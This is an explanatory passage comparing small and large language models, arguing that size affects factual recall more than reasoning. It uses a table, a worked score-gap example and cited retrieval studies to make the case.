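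Among general-purpose models of the same generation, smaller models probably lag further behind larger ones in recalling facts than in reasoning. Recall of moderately obscure facts depends heavily on size, and better training has done little to change that, while reasoning at a given size has improved quickly. The evidence that smaller models' errors are therefore more often factual is much weaker. In Hwang and colleagues' study, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers contained only slightly more misused facts than a 32-billion-parameter model's.

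Whether small models fail mainly on facts depends on the task. The table gives a reasonable first guess for a small general-purpose model that can write out its steps.

| Question | More likely main problem |
|---|---|
| Less common facts with one or two simple inferences | Recall |
| Well-known facts with many inferences | Reasoning |
| All facts in the prompt | Reasoning or misreading |
| Graduate-level science | Both |
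| A subject the model was specially trained on | Unclear without testing |

These guesses are less reliable for models with fewer than about 2 billion parameters, because such models often have trouble with facts, inferences and instructions all at once.

Missing facts may cause most of a small model's failures without explaining why it does worse than a larger model. Suppose a large model gets 80% of a set of questions right and a small one gets 40%. If supplying the facts raises these scores to 88% and 76%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 12, and missing facts account for most of the difference. If the scores instead rise to 95% and 60%, the gap only shrinks to 35 points.

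Two results described earlier look more like the second case. When Kang and colleagues added retrieved passages for HotpotQA, the gap between Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters shrank only from 17.8 to 13.6 points. In ListQA, adding the relevant Wikipedia page widened the gap between a 3-billion-parameter and a 31-billion-parameter model from 12.7 to 42.9 points, partly because both scored so low without it.

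Neither study is a clean test, because the passages in the first didn't always contain the needed facts and the pages in the second were very long. A better experiment would give models of several sizes from one family the same short list of facts, some of them irrelevant, and let each model write out its steps. If the gap between larger and smaller models remained, the larger model's advantage would lie mostly in how it uses facts, even on questions where the smaller model's first error is usually a false statement of fact.
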